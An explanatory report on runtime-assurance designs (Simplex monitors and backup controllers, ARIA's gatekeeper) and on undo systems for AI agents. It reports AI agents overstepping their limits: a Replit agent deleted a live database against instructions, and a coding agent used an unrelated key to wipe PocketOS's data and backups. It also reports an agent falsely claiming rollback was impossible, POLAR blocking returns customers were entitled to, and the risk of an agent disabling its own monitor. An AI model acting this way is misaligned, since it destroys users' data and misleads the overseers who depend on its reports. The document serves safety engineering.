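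The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, blames the SAE J3016 standard as well as Waymo. Smith had argued for four years that the standard should add a "floor" to the minimal risk condition, meaning a minimum level of safety that a stop must provide. The missing floor affects how regulators and the public should classify Waymo's cars. At level 4, a car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. Smith says that a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for help, which no human driver would do, arguably belongs at level 3.

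Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested several ways remote help might have broken down. Staff might have received more requests than they could handle, and a poor system for sorting those requests could have made the delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. If the power cut had also brought down the mobile networks, the cars could have received no help at all. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

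Waymo's account describes its practical response to the blackout. It was not addressed to Smith and does not discuss the definition of a minimal risk condition. During the blackout, the company paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised better emergency plans and more training for firefighters and police.

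More decisive cars should need less help in the next blackout. But this remedy applies only to power cuts, while Smith's covers waiting for any reason. A minimum standard would require the company to say where a car may wait when it meets something unfamiliar and nobody answers its request for help. The standard would be hard to meet because a car in a jammed street may have nowhere to pull over. That is a reason to have the car find a place to wait before it enters the junction.

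### Stoppages in 2026

Robotaxis continued to stop in awkward places, and stopping was not always harmless to their passengers. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an article on the website Oddity Central that draws on a statement by the traffic police. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear nine days later.

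On 4 July, Waymo's cars got caught in the traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the road. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in an online register of incidents, adds that some had to be towed and that nobody was hurt. A car can wait in a queue and then drive off if its battery is charged, but once the battery is flat it blocks the cars behind it, which use up their own charge while they wait.

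According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. Engineers can't choose a safe state in advance for a situation they haven't imagined. They can only give the car a general rule, such as "stop and ask", and hope that stopping is acceptable wherever the car is.

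Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, and several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can get stuck together, much as a staged release limits how many servers receive a faulty program. Reducing the fleet in advance works for a forecast storm, but in Wuhan there was no such warning, and only the number of cars that shared the fault limited how many stopped.

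## How can a controller keep a safe state within reach?

Control engineers can require a machine to always stay in a state from which a simple, trusted controller could keep it safe. As long as it does, a controller that nobody fully trusts can operate it. For example, a robotaxi can find a place to wait before it enters a junction, so that it still has a way out if the street ahead jams.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

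The method goes back to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Sha's later summary, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough for engineers to prove correct, while the other is fast but too complicated for that. A small trusted program lets the fast one rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

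Steering is harder to check, because there may be no test of whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check where the command leads. If the simple controller could still cope with the resulting state, the command goes through, and otherwise the trusted software rejects it. This design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

- The main controller is capable, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network or a human pilot.
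- The backup controller is simple, and engineers have verified that it can keep the machine safe from certain states. All the states from which it can do so make up the recoverable set.
- The monitor predicts where the machine is heading and hands control to the backup before the machine leaves the recoverable set.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary software uses the control rules of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should therefore keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

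The monitor has to look further ahead than the next moment. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that a moving machine has inertia, so by the time the next state looks unsafe, it may be too late to correct course. "Runtime assurance" is a general term for methods that check a machine's safety while it is running.

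### From short guarantees to a lasting one

Suppose a machine changes state in steps. Its next state depends on its present state *x*, a command *u* and a disturbance *w*, such as a gust of wind:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *w*ₜ).

The model consists of the function *f* and a set *W* of disturbances that might occur. Let *S* be the set of safe states, and let *K* be a set of states from which the backup controller keeps the machine in *S* forever, whichever disturbances in *W* occur. *K* contains only states that engineers have shown to be recoverable, so it may be smaller than the full recoverable set.

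The monitor accepts a plan of *H* steps only if two conditions hold for every possible sequence of disturbances:

1. All the states the machine passes through, *x*₁ to *x*_H, are in *S*.
2. The last state, *x*_H, is in *K*.

If the monitor refuses a plan, or no plan arrives, the backup takes over.

A proof by induction shows that a machine that starts in *K* will never be unsafe. Suppose it has completed *n* plans safely and is in *K*, as it is at the start, when *n* is zero. If the monitor accepts the next plan, condition 1 keeps the machine safe while the plan runs, and condition 2 returns it to *K*, so the same is true after *n* + 1 plans. If the monitor rejects it, the backup takes over in *K* and keeps the machine safe from then on. The main controller can resume whenever the monitor accepts a new plan from the machine's current state.

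The guarantee has no time limit, even though the monitor checks only *H* steps ahead, because condition 2 restricts the state in which a plan can end. With condition 1 alone, a plan could end with a car too close to a wall to stop. The monitor would then reject every further plan, but the backup could not prevent the crash.

Consider a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary truck. The backup controller needs 0.5 seconds to take effect and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before it begins to brake and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. In general, a car with speed *v* and a clear distance *d* ahead is in *K* if

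*d* ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/12.

If the truck is 35 metres away, the car is in *K*. The main controller proposes to hold its speed for one second, which would leave 20 metres clear. The car would hit nothing during that second, but the monitor rejects the plan because 20 metres is less than 26.25 metres. If the car carried out the plan and only then switched to the backup, it would hit the truck at about 8.7 m/s. The monitor would accept a plan to hold the same speed for half a second, which would leave 27.5 metres. It would also accept a plan that slowed the car to 12.7 m/s by the time 20 metres remained.

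The proof requires both conditions to hold for every disturbance in *W*. If each plan instead has a small, independent chance of ending outside *K*, the risk builds up from plan to plan. Uncertainty about a fixed property of the machine, such as the weight of its load, doesn't build up this way, because if the assumed range includes the true weight, it does so for every plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, consider this kind of uncertainty, so they can aim for a single probability, say 99%, that the machine stays safe at all times.

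### When a plan stops halfway

The induction assumes that each accepted plan runs to its end. Suppose a car overtakes a truck on a country road. The plan is safe at every step and ends with the car back in its own lane, where it can brake to a stop. But if the main controller fails halfway through and the backup brakes, the car stops in the path of oncoming traffic.

One remedy is to keep the rest of the plan as the fallback, so the overtaking car would finish overtaking. Wabersich and Zeilinger's controller searches for a new safe plan at every step. If it finds none, it follows the last safe plan it found to its end, where a controller already known to be safe takes over. Mehmood and colleagues store a checked sequence of commands, which the machine uses if a new check fails or takes too long.

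This works only if the machine can still carry out the stored plan, which it can't do if a person has pressed the stop button or if the fault that stopped the main controller has also disabled the accelerator. If such interruptions are possible, condition 2 must hold at every step when one might occur, so *x*₁ to *x*_H must all be in *K*. Any delay before the backup takes effect must also be counted, as the half-second is in the stopping distance.

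The stricter condition rules out some useful plans. The car could overtake only if it could brake and drop back behind the truck from any point, or if the oncoming lane was clear for long enough for the car to stop there and move away again. Designers have to decide which interruptions are likely enough to justify giving up those plans.

### Results from aircraft

The US Air Force has relied on a backup manoeuvre for years. Its F-16 fighters carry Auto GCAS, a system that predicts when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, perhaps because the pilot has fainted in a tight turn. It then rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to accidents of this kind and reports that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the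 system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its page *Auto GCAS*.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so an early intervention could spoil a legitimate manoeuvre. In its published requirements, Air Combat Command therefore says that the system should activate only when it has to. The system must then wait until the aircraft is close to the edge of the recoverable set, which leaves less room for error.

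Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that takes over gradually. Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. From this it calculates a margin *h*, which measures how close the aircraft would come to any limit and whether it would end up in a known safe set. It then mixes the two controllers' commands:

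command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β*h*).

The constant β sets how quickly the backup gains influence. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At the edge of the recoverable set, *h* is 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, away from the forbidden airspace.

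In September 2024, the researchers and the Air Force Test Pilot School tested Guardrails on a modified F-16. A pilot tried to break the limits over five flights and 14 test scenarios. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and it did so while the pilot tried to fly first above that range and then below it. In others, Guardrails turned the aircraft away from forbidden airspace while the pilot was steering towards it. An earlier version had brought a small drone flying at over 100 km/h to a stop before it crossed a boundary.

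Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the force on the pilot briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails kept its commands within the limit, but the aircraft's response overshot them because the real control system was more complicated than the model. The software also intervened rather far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it.

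At 95% confidence, 14 successes in 14 trials would not rule out a failure rate of up to 19%. The case for Guardrails therefore depends mainly on its mathematical proof, which in turn depends on the model it uses.

Mehmood and colleagues tested their version in simulations with up to 15 F-16s crossing a circle at once. Aircraft collided when neural networks steered them directly. With a monitor checking the networks' commands, all 15 aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. This shows that the system can be safe even if its main controller is unreliable, at least when the simulated world matches the monitor's model.

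### From aircraft to AI agents

In 2024, ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, began a programme to extend this approach to advanced AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan. AI systems would help experts build a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and would then search for proofs that a proposed AI controller was safe in that model. A "gatekeeper" would allow the controller to act only within the proven limits.

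Dalrymple asked for controllers with safety guarantees over a finite horizon, and for a backup policy to switch to when the main controller failed verification. The backup could perform worse, but it had to meet the safety requirements in a wider range of situations.

A condition on the state in which each plan ends must connect these requirements, because otherwise verification might fail when the backup can no longer help. Suppose an AI controller uses batteries to meet the evening demand for electricity, with the grid's conventional software as the backup. That software can cope with the sudden loss of a 1,000-megawatt power station if the batteries can replace it for half an hour, which takes 500 megawatt-hours. The monitor should refuse a plan that meets all demand until 8 p.m. but leaves only 300 megawatt-hours, because the plan is safe for its whole horizon but leaves the backup without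 enough energy.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop the machine learning for this work. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities the programme needed would probably soon exist anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable.

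The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026 under a new programme director. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs. In the first version, the programme hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind gatekeepers. Ammann thinks a timely international agreement on this is now less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The thesis still includes a main controller with a monitor and a backup as one of several possible applications.

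Neither reason for the change counts against the induction argument. But ARIA will no longer fund a team to develop general methods for training controllers that have safety guarantees and a backup, so the best evidence that the method works still comes from machines whose physics is well understood.

Other proposals adjust how far ahead the verification has to look. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) suggests deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it for a further period. Defenders argue that even short guarantees are useful, because the monitor in a Simplex design only has to check that the system will stay recoverable over the next few steps. They would also compare incoming observations with the model's predictions, and disable the AI or switch to a backup if the two disagreed.

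A shorter planning horizon makes each check easier, but it doesn't by itself make the whole run safer. If the chance of a model error is the same at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is the same whether they form one long plan or a hundred short ones. Safety improves when the controller measures the actual state before each new plan. If an unknown wind can push a drone up to 1 metre off course every second, the drone could be 100 metres off course after 100 seconds. Measuring its position every 10 seconds limits the uncertainty to about 10 metres, but the verifier then has only 10 seconds to check each plan.

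Monitoring for anomalies is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal that it isn't. One critic's objection that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee is therefore too strong, but it does expose a difficulty with the remedy, since the backup's own guarantee usually depends on the same model.

### What has to be true for the backup to work

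Suppose the road in the car example is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 35.6 metres to stop. If it has 26.25 metres clear, the monitor's calculation still puts it in *K*, but the car will hit the truck at about 8.7 m/s. The proof contains no error, but the model it relies on didn't include a road this slippery.

Engineers can widen the model to include everything that might plausibly happen, even if it then also includes things that can't. A car that always assumes a wet road will be safe on a dry one, but will keep more distance than it needs. Learning the model from data doesn't remove the problem. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that one common method, which fits the coefficients of a formula chosen in advance, becomes overconfident if the formula is wrong. More data of the same kind could then narrow the error bars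 without making them accurate.

The model can also omit something. Guardrails used a simplified aircraft model with no wind and no equation for airspeed, and in some tests the F-16 lost speed rapidly. The researchers suggest adding limits on the aircraft's angle to prevent this.

The monitor must also know the machine's current state. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, supervised by Sha, describes laboratory cars that sometimes collided because a camera system got their positions wrong. Crenshaw improved the system until it located the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. The improved system also reported a confidence level, so that other software could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

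Finding *K* can be difficult even with a perfect model. If engineers divided each of the eight variables in the Guardrails model into 100 values, they would have 10¹⁶ combinations to examine. They can avoid this by starting with a small *K*, such as "stationary" or "flying level and away from the boundary". Any state from which the backup can safely reach *K* is also recoverable, and a simulation can check during operation whether a state qualifies. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) instead designs backup controllers to work over the largest possible region, because earlier designs guaranteed safety only over a small one. The method applies to linear systems, which are much easier to analyse than most real machines.

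"Safe for ever" is also an idealisation. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fall back on flying in separate circles, which gives people time to intervene. But the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel, so the guarantee depends on someone intervening in time, as Waymo's stopped cars depended on remote staff. It is even harder to say which end states are acceptable when a plan involves people.

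Engineers disagree about how much to demand of the backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school of thought requires thorough verification of the backup and the monitor, while another makes no assumptions about the backup. Mehmood and colleagues follow the second. Their backup may be a neural network that makes mistakes, because the monitor checks every sequence of commands before relying on it. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the backup in advance, but the system depends even more on the model.

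That dependence matters most when the monitor detects an anomaly. Suppose ice forms on an aircraft's wings and the aircraft stops responding as the model predicts. The monitor detects the mismatch and switches to the backup. But engineers calculated the recoverable set for an aircraft without ice, so nobody knows whether the aircraft is still in it. They can trust the backup in this situation only if they have separate evidence that it works. The 747's control rules had such evidence from decades of flights in all kinds of weather. An untried backup for a new kind of AI agent would have none. Disabling the system is also safe only if the work can stop at that point without harm.

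Finally, the switch has to happen in time. If the car's backup took one second to act instead of half a second, the stopping distance would rise from 26.25 to 33.75 metres. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify the backup's timing and to show that faults in the main controller can't corrupt the backup or the software that switches to it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate compartments, to do this for neural networks. The hypervisor limits delays and keeps the compartments from interfering with each other's memory.

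This separation matters more for an AI agent that works through software tools. A faulty autopilot doesn't search for ways to change its monitor, but an agent with permission to manage the computer it runs on could stop the monitor, perhaps only to free memory for its task. The monitor and the backup therefore have to run where the agent has no permission to change anything.

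## How well do undo systems for AI agents work?

In July 2025 an AI agent made by Replit, an online programming company, deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 business executives and a similar number of companies. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to change nothing without permission. After the deletion the agent wrote that rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback anyway and it worked. Replit then began separating customers' live databases from the ones its agent works on, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

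In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reported that the agent had run into a login problem on a test system and used an access key from an unrelated file to delete the storage volume that held them at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the request had gone through an older interface without the usual delay before deletion. Railway added the delay to that interface and recovered the data from its own copies.

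Both companies got their data back because a copy survived somewhere the agent had not touched. PocketOS's own backups failed because the same key could delete both the data and the backups. Replit's rollback worked, and only the agent's statement about it was wrong. A service's operators are the ones to ask whether its data can be restored, since an agent can answer confidently without having checked.

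Researchers have built systems meant to make recovery depend less on luck. Most of these systems sit between the agent and its tools and adapt methods from databases.

### Holding effects back until commit

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, apply Gray's rule that real actions wait until commit. For each tool, a programmer writes a short adapter that states which data the tool touches and what kind of effect it has. Atomix treats the main kinds differently:

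- It carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel reservation, at once. If the work fails later, it compensates for them in reverse order.
- It holds back changes it can buffer, such as edits to local files, and discards them if the work fails.
- It holds back irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, and releases them only at commit.

Suppose an agent using Atomix reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then tries to email a confirmation. The reservations go through immediately, but Atomix queues the email and notifies the agent that it has done so. If a reservation fails, Atomix cancels the others and drops the email.

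When several agents share the same data, Atomix also has to know that no earlier work on that data is still unfinished. It gives each transaction *T* a number *e*(*T*) that fixes its place in the order. For each resource *r*, such as a customer's order, it keeps a marker called a frontier. The frontier reaches a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches *r* has finished. *T* may commit only if

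frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change.

If an earlier transaction changes something *T* has already read, Atomix aborts *T* and retries it with the new value. Without this, one agent could cancel an order while another, working from an old copy, changed its delivery address.

The researchers tested whether Atomix would hold back emails that should never go out. They interrupted the work in five ways, including a tool failure, a timeout and a veto by a final check, with 100 trials of each. They compared Atomix with their own simplified versions of other methods:

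| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the right class | 0 |

Atomix let no unwanted emails through, and like every other method it still delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods also let no unwanted emails through once programmers had set them up for the email tool, but this took 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The fourth row matters most in practice, because the protection depends on whether a person has classified each tool correctly.

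Atomix's advantage was less clear in recovering from faults. In simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, far more than a real service would tolerate. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly, while most other methods completed between 0 and 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and trying again completed 16 of 30, and the difference from Atomix was not statistically significant. The case for Atomix over checkpoints therefore rests on the emails and on how it handles agents that work at the same time.

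Atomix has several limitations. As with a saga, other people can see and act on a reservation that Atomix later cancels. If a transaction ends with two emails and the second keeps failing, the first has already been sent. Atomix doesn't protect calls that bypass the adapters. An agent that needs a reply to an email before it can continue can't get one while the email is queued, just as Gray's machine can't measure a hole it hasn't drilled.

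Atomix does not check whether sending an email is a good idea. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole task before anything is sent. Cordon makes local changes in a separate copy of the files, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results came from which. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself. Cordon's record connects the message to the log, so Cordon can stop the message if the channel is not allowed to receive secrets, even if the summary does not reproduce the key exactly.

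Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. In one, a routine-looking helper command altered a file that controls remote logins. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences, such as permission rules and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the rules it enforces also define what counts as a violation in the test, which makes the result less impressive. The test shows that checking a whole task can catch harmful combinations of steps that step-by-step checks miss, but not how well Cordon would handle harms its designers hadn't listed.

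The rollback test is more informative because it compares Cordon with tools that programmers already use. The researchers ran five faulty sequences of actions three times each, undid them, and checked whether the work could continue. With Cordon, the work could continue in all 15 trials, and the rollback typically took about 4 milliseconds. The ordinary restore command in Git, a program that keeps versions of code, typically left 73 differences behind, and the work could never continue. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials. It failed where the agent had changed the files' access permissions, which Git does not fully record.

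Approving every risky action raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Rejecting every one cut it to 23.6 because the work ended sooner. On two sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon can't hold back effects it can't observe, such as those of an unsupported plug-in, and it can't recall a message it has released. If the machine crashes while a command is running, a person may have to find out how far the command got.

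### Undoing what has already happened

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of cooperating agents. As in any saga, compensations run in reverse order. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so if a trip's flight booking fails, it can find the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense and replan only those. It keeps this record outside the language model because models tend to lose track of details in long conversations, and an agent can't cancel a booking without the booking number.

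Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM, an undo system for AI agents, on planning puzzles. In one, a family has to collect relatives from the airport and cook a turkey for dinner at six, and someone must stay at home while the oven is on. Then one relative's plane is three hours late. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, allowed only half an hour for an hour's drive, shortened the cooking time and moved dinner to half past six. SagaLLM returns everyone in the plan to their last saved position, gathers the old and new constraints, and has separate small agents check the result.

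Such puzzles test whether a system can repair a schedule, but they don't include hotels that refuse cancellations or airlines that keep the fare. Chang and Geng describe compensation as a return to the original state, but their travel example cancels the flight "with applicable fees", so the customer doesn't get all their money back. Compensation also can't undo actions that can't be cancelled, such as sending an email. In the Atomix test, the simplified saga let 80% of the unwanted emails out.

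A different approach suits an agent whose job is to repair computer systems. When an online service fails, the agent may try several repairs, and some may make matters worse. Yinfang Chen and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, divide this work among agents that detect, diagnose and repair failures, and add one that undoes repairs. Their safety rule, called Transactional No-Regression, works roughly like this:

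1. The system saves a checkpoint and measures how severe the failure is.
2. The repair agent carries out a limited number of commands, which the system records in order.
3. The system measures the severity again. If it has risen, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. Otherwise the repair stays.

The rule lets the agent experiment, since a failed attempt should leave the service no worse than before. On two collections of test failures, *STRATUS* repaired at least 1.5 times as many as earlier agents did. This result reflects the whole system's performance, so it is only indirect evidence of how reliably the undo works.

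The rule also works only as well as its measure of severity. If the measure counts error messages and slow responses, a repair that silently deletes old customer records will look like an improvement and won't be undone. Undoing a bad repair also doesn't help customers who got errors or wrong answers while it was running. These risks may be acceptable for a service that is already down.

### Looking for a way back before acting

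POLAR scores how far an agent can recover from an action but does not carry out the recovery. When an agent proposes an action, POLAR searches a hand-written list of inverses and compensations for a sequence that would lead back to the earlier state. It refuses the action if it finds no such sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger models often did worse with POLAR. One model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. There, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are entitled to request even if the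 shop can't undo them afterwards.

The improvement on airline tasks may not come from the search. The airline list contained no exact inverses, so when the researchers set POLAR to accept only exact inverses, it blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. A weak agent that makes many wrong bookings scores higher if something stops it from booking at all. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a benefit over blanket refusal, and that a task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

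POLAR doesn't carry out the inverse it finds or test whether it would work. If it approves a booking because a cancellation exists, and the airline's cancellation system is down the next day, the booking stands. An omission from the list can also lead it to approve an action with an irreversible side effect.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Many agent programs can return to a checkpoint after a crash or at a user's request. This resets the agent's record of its work but doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. This is the output commit problem again, and language models make it harder.

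*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user asks to send $500 to Bob. The agent invents a reference number and makes the transfer. It then contacts a service for confirming receipts, but Bob controls the service and it returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The program restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent, with no record of having paid, pays Bob again.

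Banks guard against repeated requests by ignoring any that reuse a reference number. This works if the sender repeats its request exactly, which a conventional program can do by saving the number before using it. An agent restored to an earlier state generates the request again with a new number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. Setting the model to always choose its most probable output doesn't reliably help, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

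In the researchers' experiment, which used a simulated bank and one language model, all ten restorations led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restoration led to none. The researchers also found user reports of similar problems, including repeated emails and card charges, for all 12 of the widely used agent programs they examined. None of the programs guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. A maintainer of one, LangGraph, confirmed the problem and said it was hard to fix in the program's current design. Google warns in the documentation for its Agent Development Kit that rewinding a session does not undo effects outside it.

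Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval that has already been used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. If the server checks only that the approval is genuine, the second deletion goes through, as it did in both of the researchers' attempts. The server should prevent this by keeping a list of used approvals, which is an old technique. A server that did so rejected every attempt.

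ACRFence, a proposed safeguard against repeated payments, would keep a log of every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a restoration, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally change, such as reference numbers, and checks those that indicate the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. If the call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the old response and sends nothing. Otherwise, it blocks the call, shows what happened before, and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the work.

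Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but had not built the defence. If the user owes Bob two payments of $500, the comparison may mistake the second for a repeat. An attacker could also try to word a repeat so that it looks new. Even a perfect ACRFence would only prevent the second payment, not reverse the first. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) goes further by stating the requirements as a machine-checked model. It tests five agent programs against them and supplies a repair for the component that saves and loads checkpoints.

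### Five classes of tools

All these systems need someone to decide which actions an agent can take back. Waghmare and Sufi propose a common scale:

| Class | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A known further action makes up for it at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
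| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall it or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action takes the highest class that any of its effects requires, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The class can depend on the details of a request; for example, previewing a file edit ranks lower than making it.

The researchers classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% were irreversible and only 15% allowed exact restoration. These are draft judgements, made with the help of AI, about what the tools could do. They don't measure how often agents do something irreversible in practice.

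A review raised doubts about the judgements. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six lower. The disagreement was greatest over exact restoration. Of the 31 tools the draft placed in R1, Sufi left one there and moved 30 to a higher class. Sufi agreed with the draft on 30 of the 34 irreversible tools in the review.

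Waghmare and Sufi attribute many of the differences to unsettled questions, such as how to treat possible observers and who has to carry out the recovery. They don't treat the 50.7% match as a measure of accuracy, because the reviewer was not independent and some of the AI suggestions were wrong. Even so, the two sets of ratings almost never agreed on the class of actions where restoration is possible, which is a warning for anyone who plans to let agents act freely in that class.

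The standard lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive, but it has no label for compensation. When the researchers translated these labels into the five classes, the result differed from the draft for 118 of 481 tools.

### When undo destroys someone else's work

In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the whole saved copy erased someone else's later edit every time. Restoring the copy only if nobody had changed the file after the agent did preserved that later edit, but left the agent's mistake for someone to deal with. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged if both had changed the same line.

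Databases behaved similarly. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the row that person had added.

One undo procedure in Git removes the most recent saved change, which is the agent's only if nobody has saved anything since. When a colleague had saved a later change, the procedure removed that change from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. A simple check that the latest change was still the agent's prevented this, though someone then had to remove the agent's change another way.

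Some undo procedures failed even when nobody else was involved. When used partway through a Git merge, which combines two lines of work, the standard undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. The result of closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft depended on the browser, so no single class can be right for that action everywhere. In the versions tested, Chromium and Firefox restored plain text when the researchers reopened the tab, but Safari did not, and none of them restored formatted text.

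The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails in general. They also made the edits one at a time. Two people saving at the same moment, or a change that arrives between the check and the rollback, might cause further failures.

### How often would an agent have to ask?

A system that asks a person before every action it can't undo is safe only if people can keep up with the requests. To estimate the burden, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted where their system would have asked for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without asking for approval.

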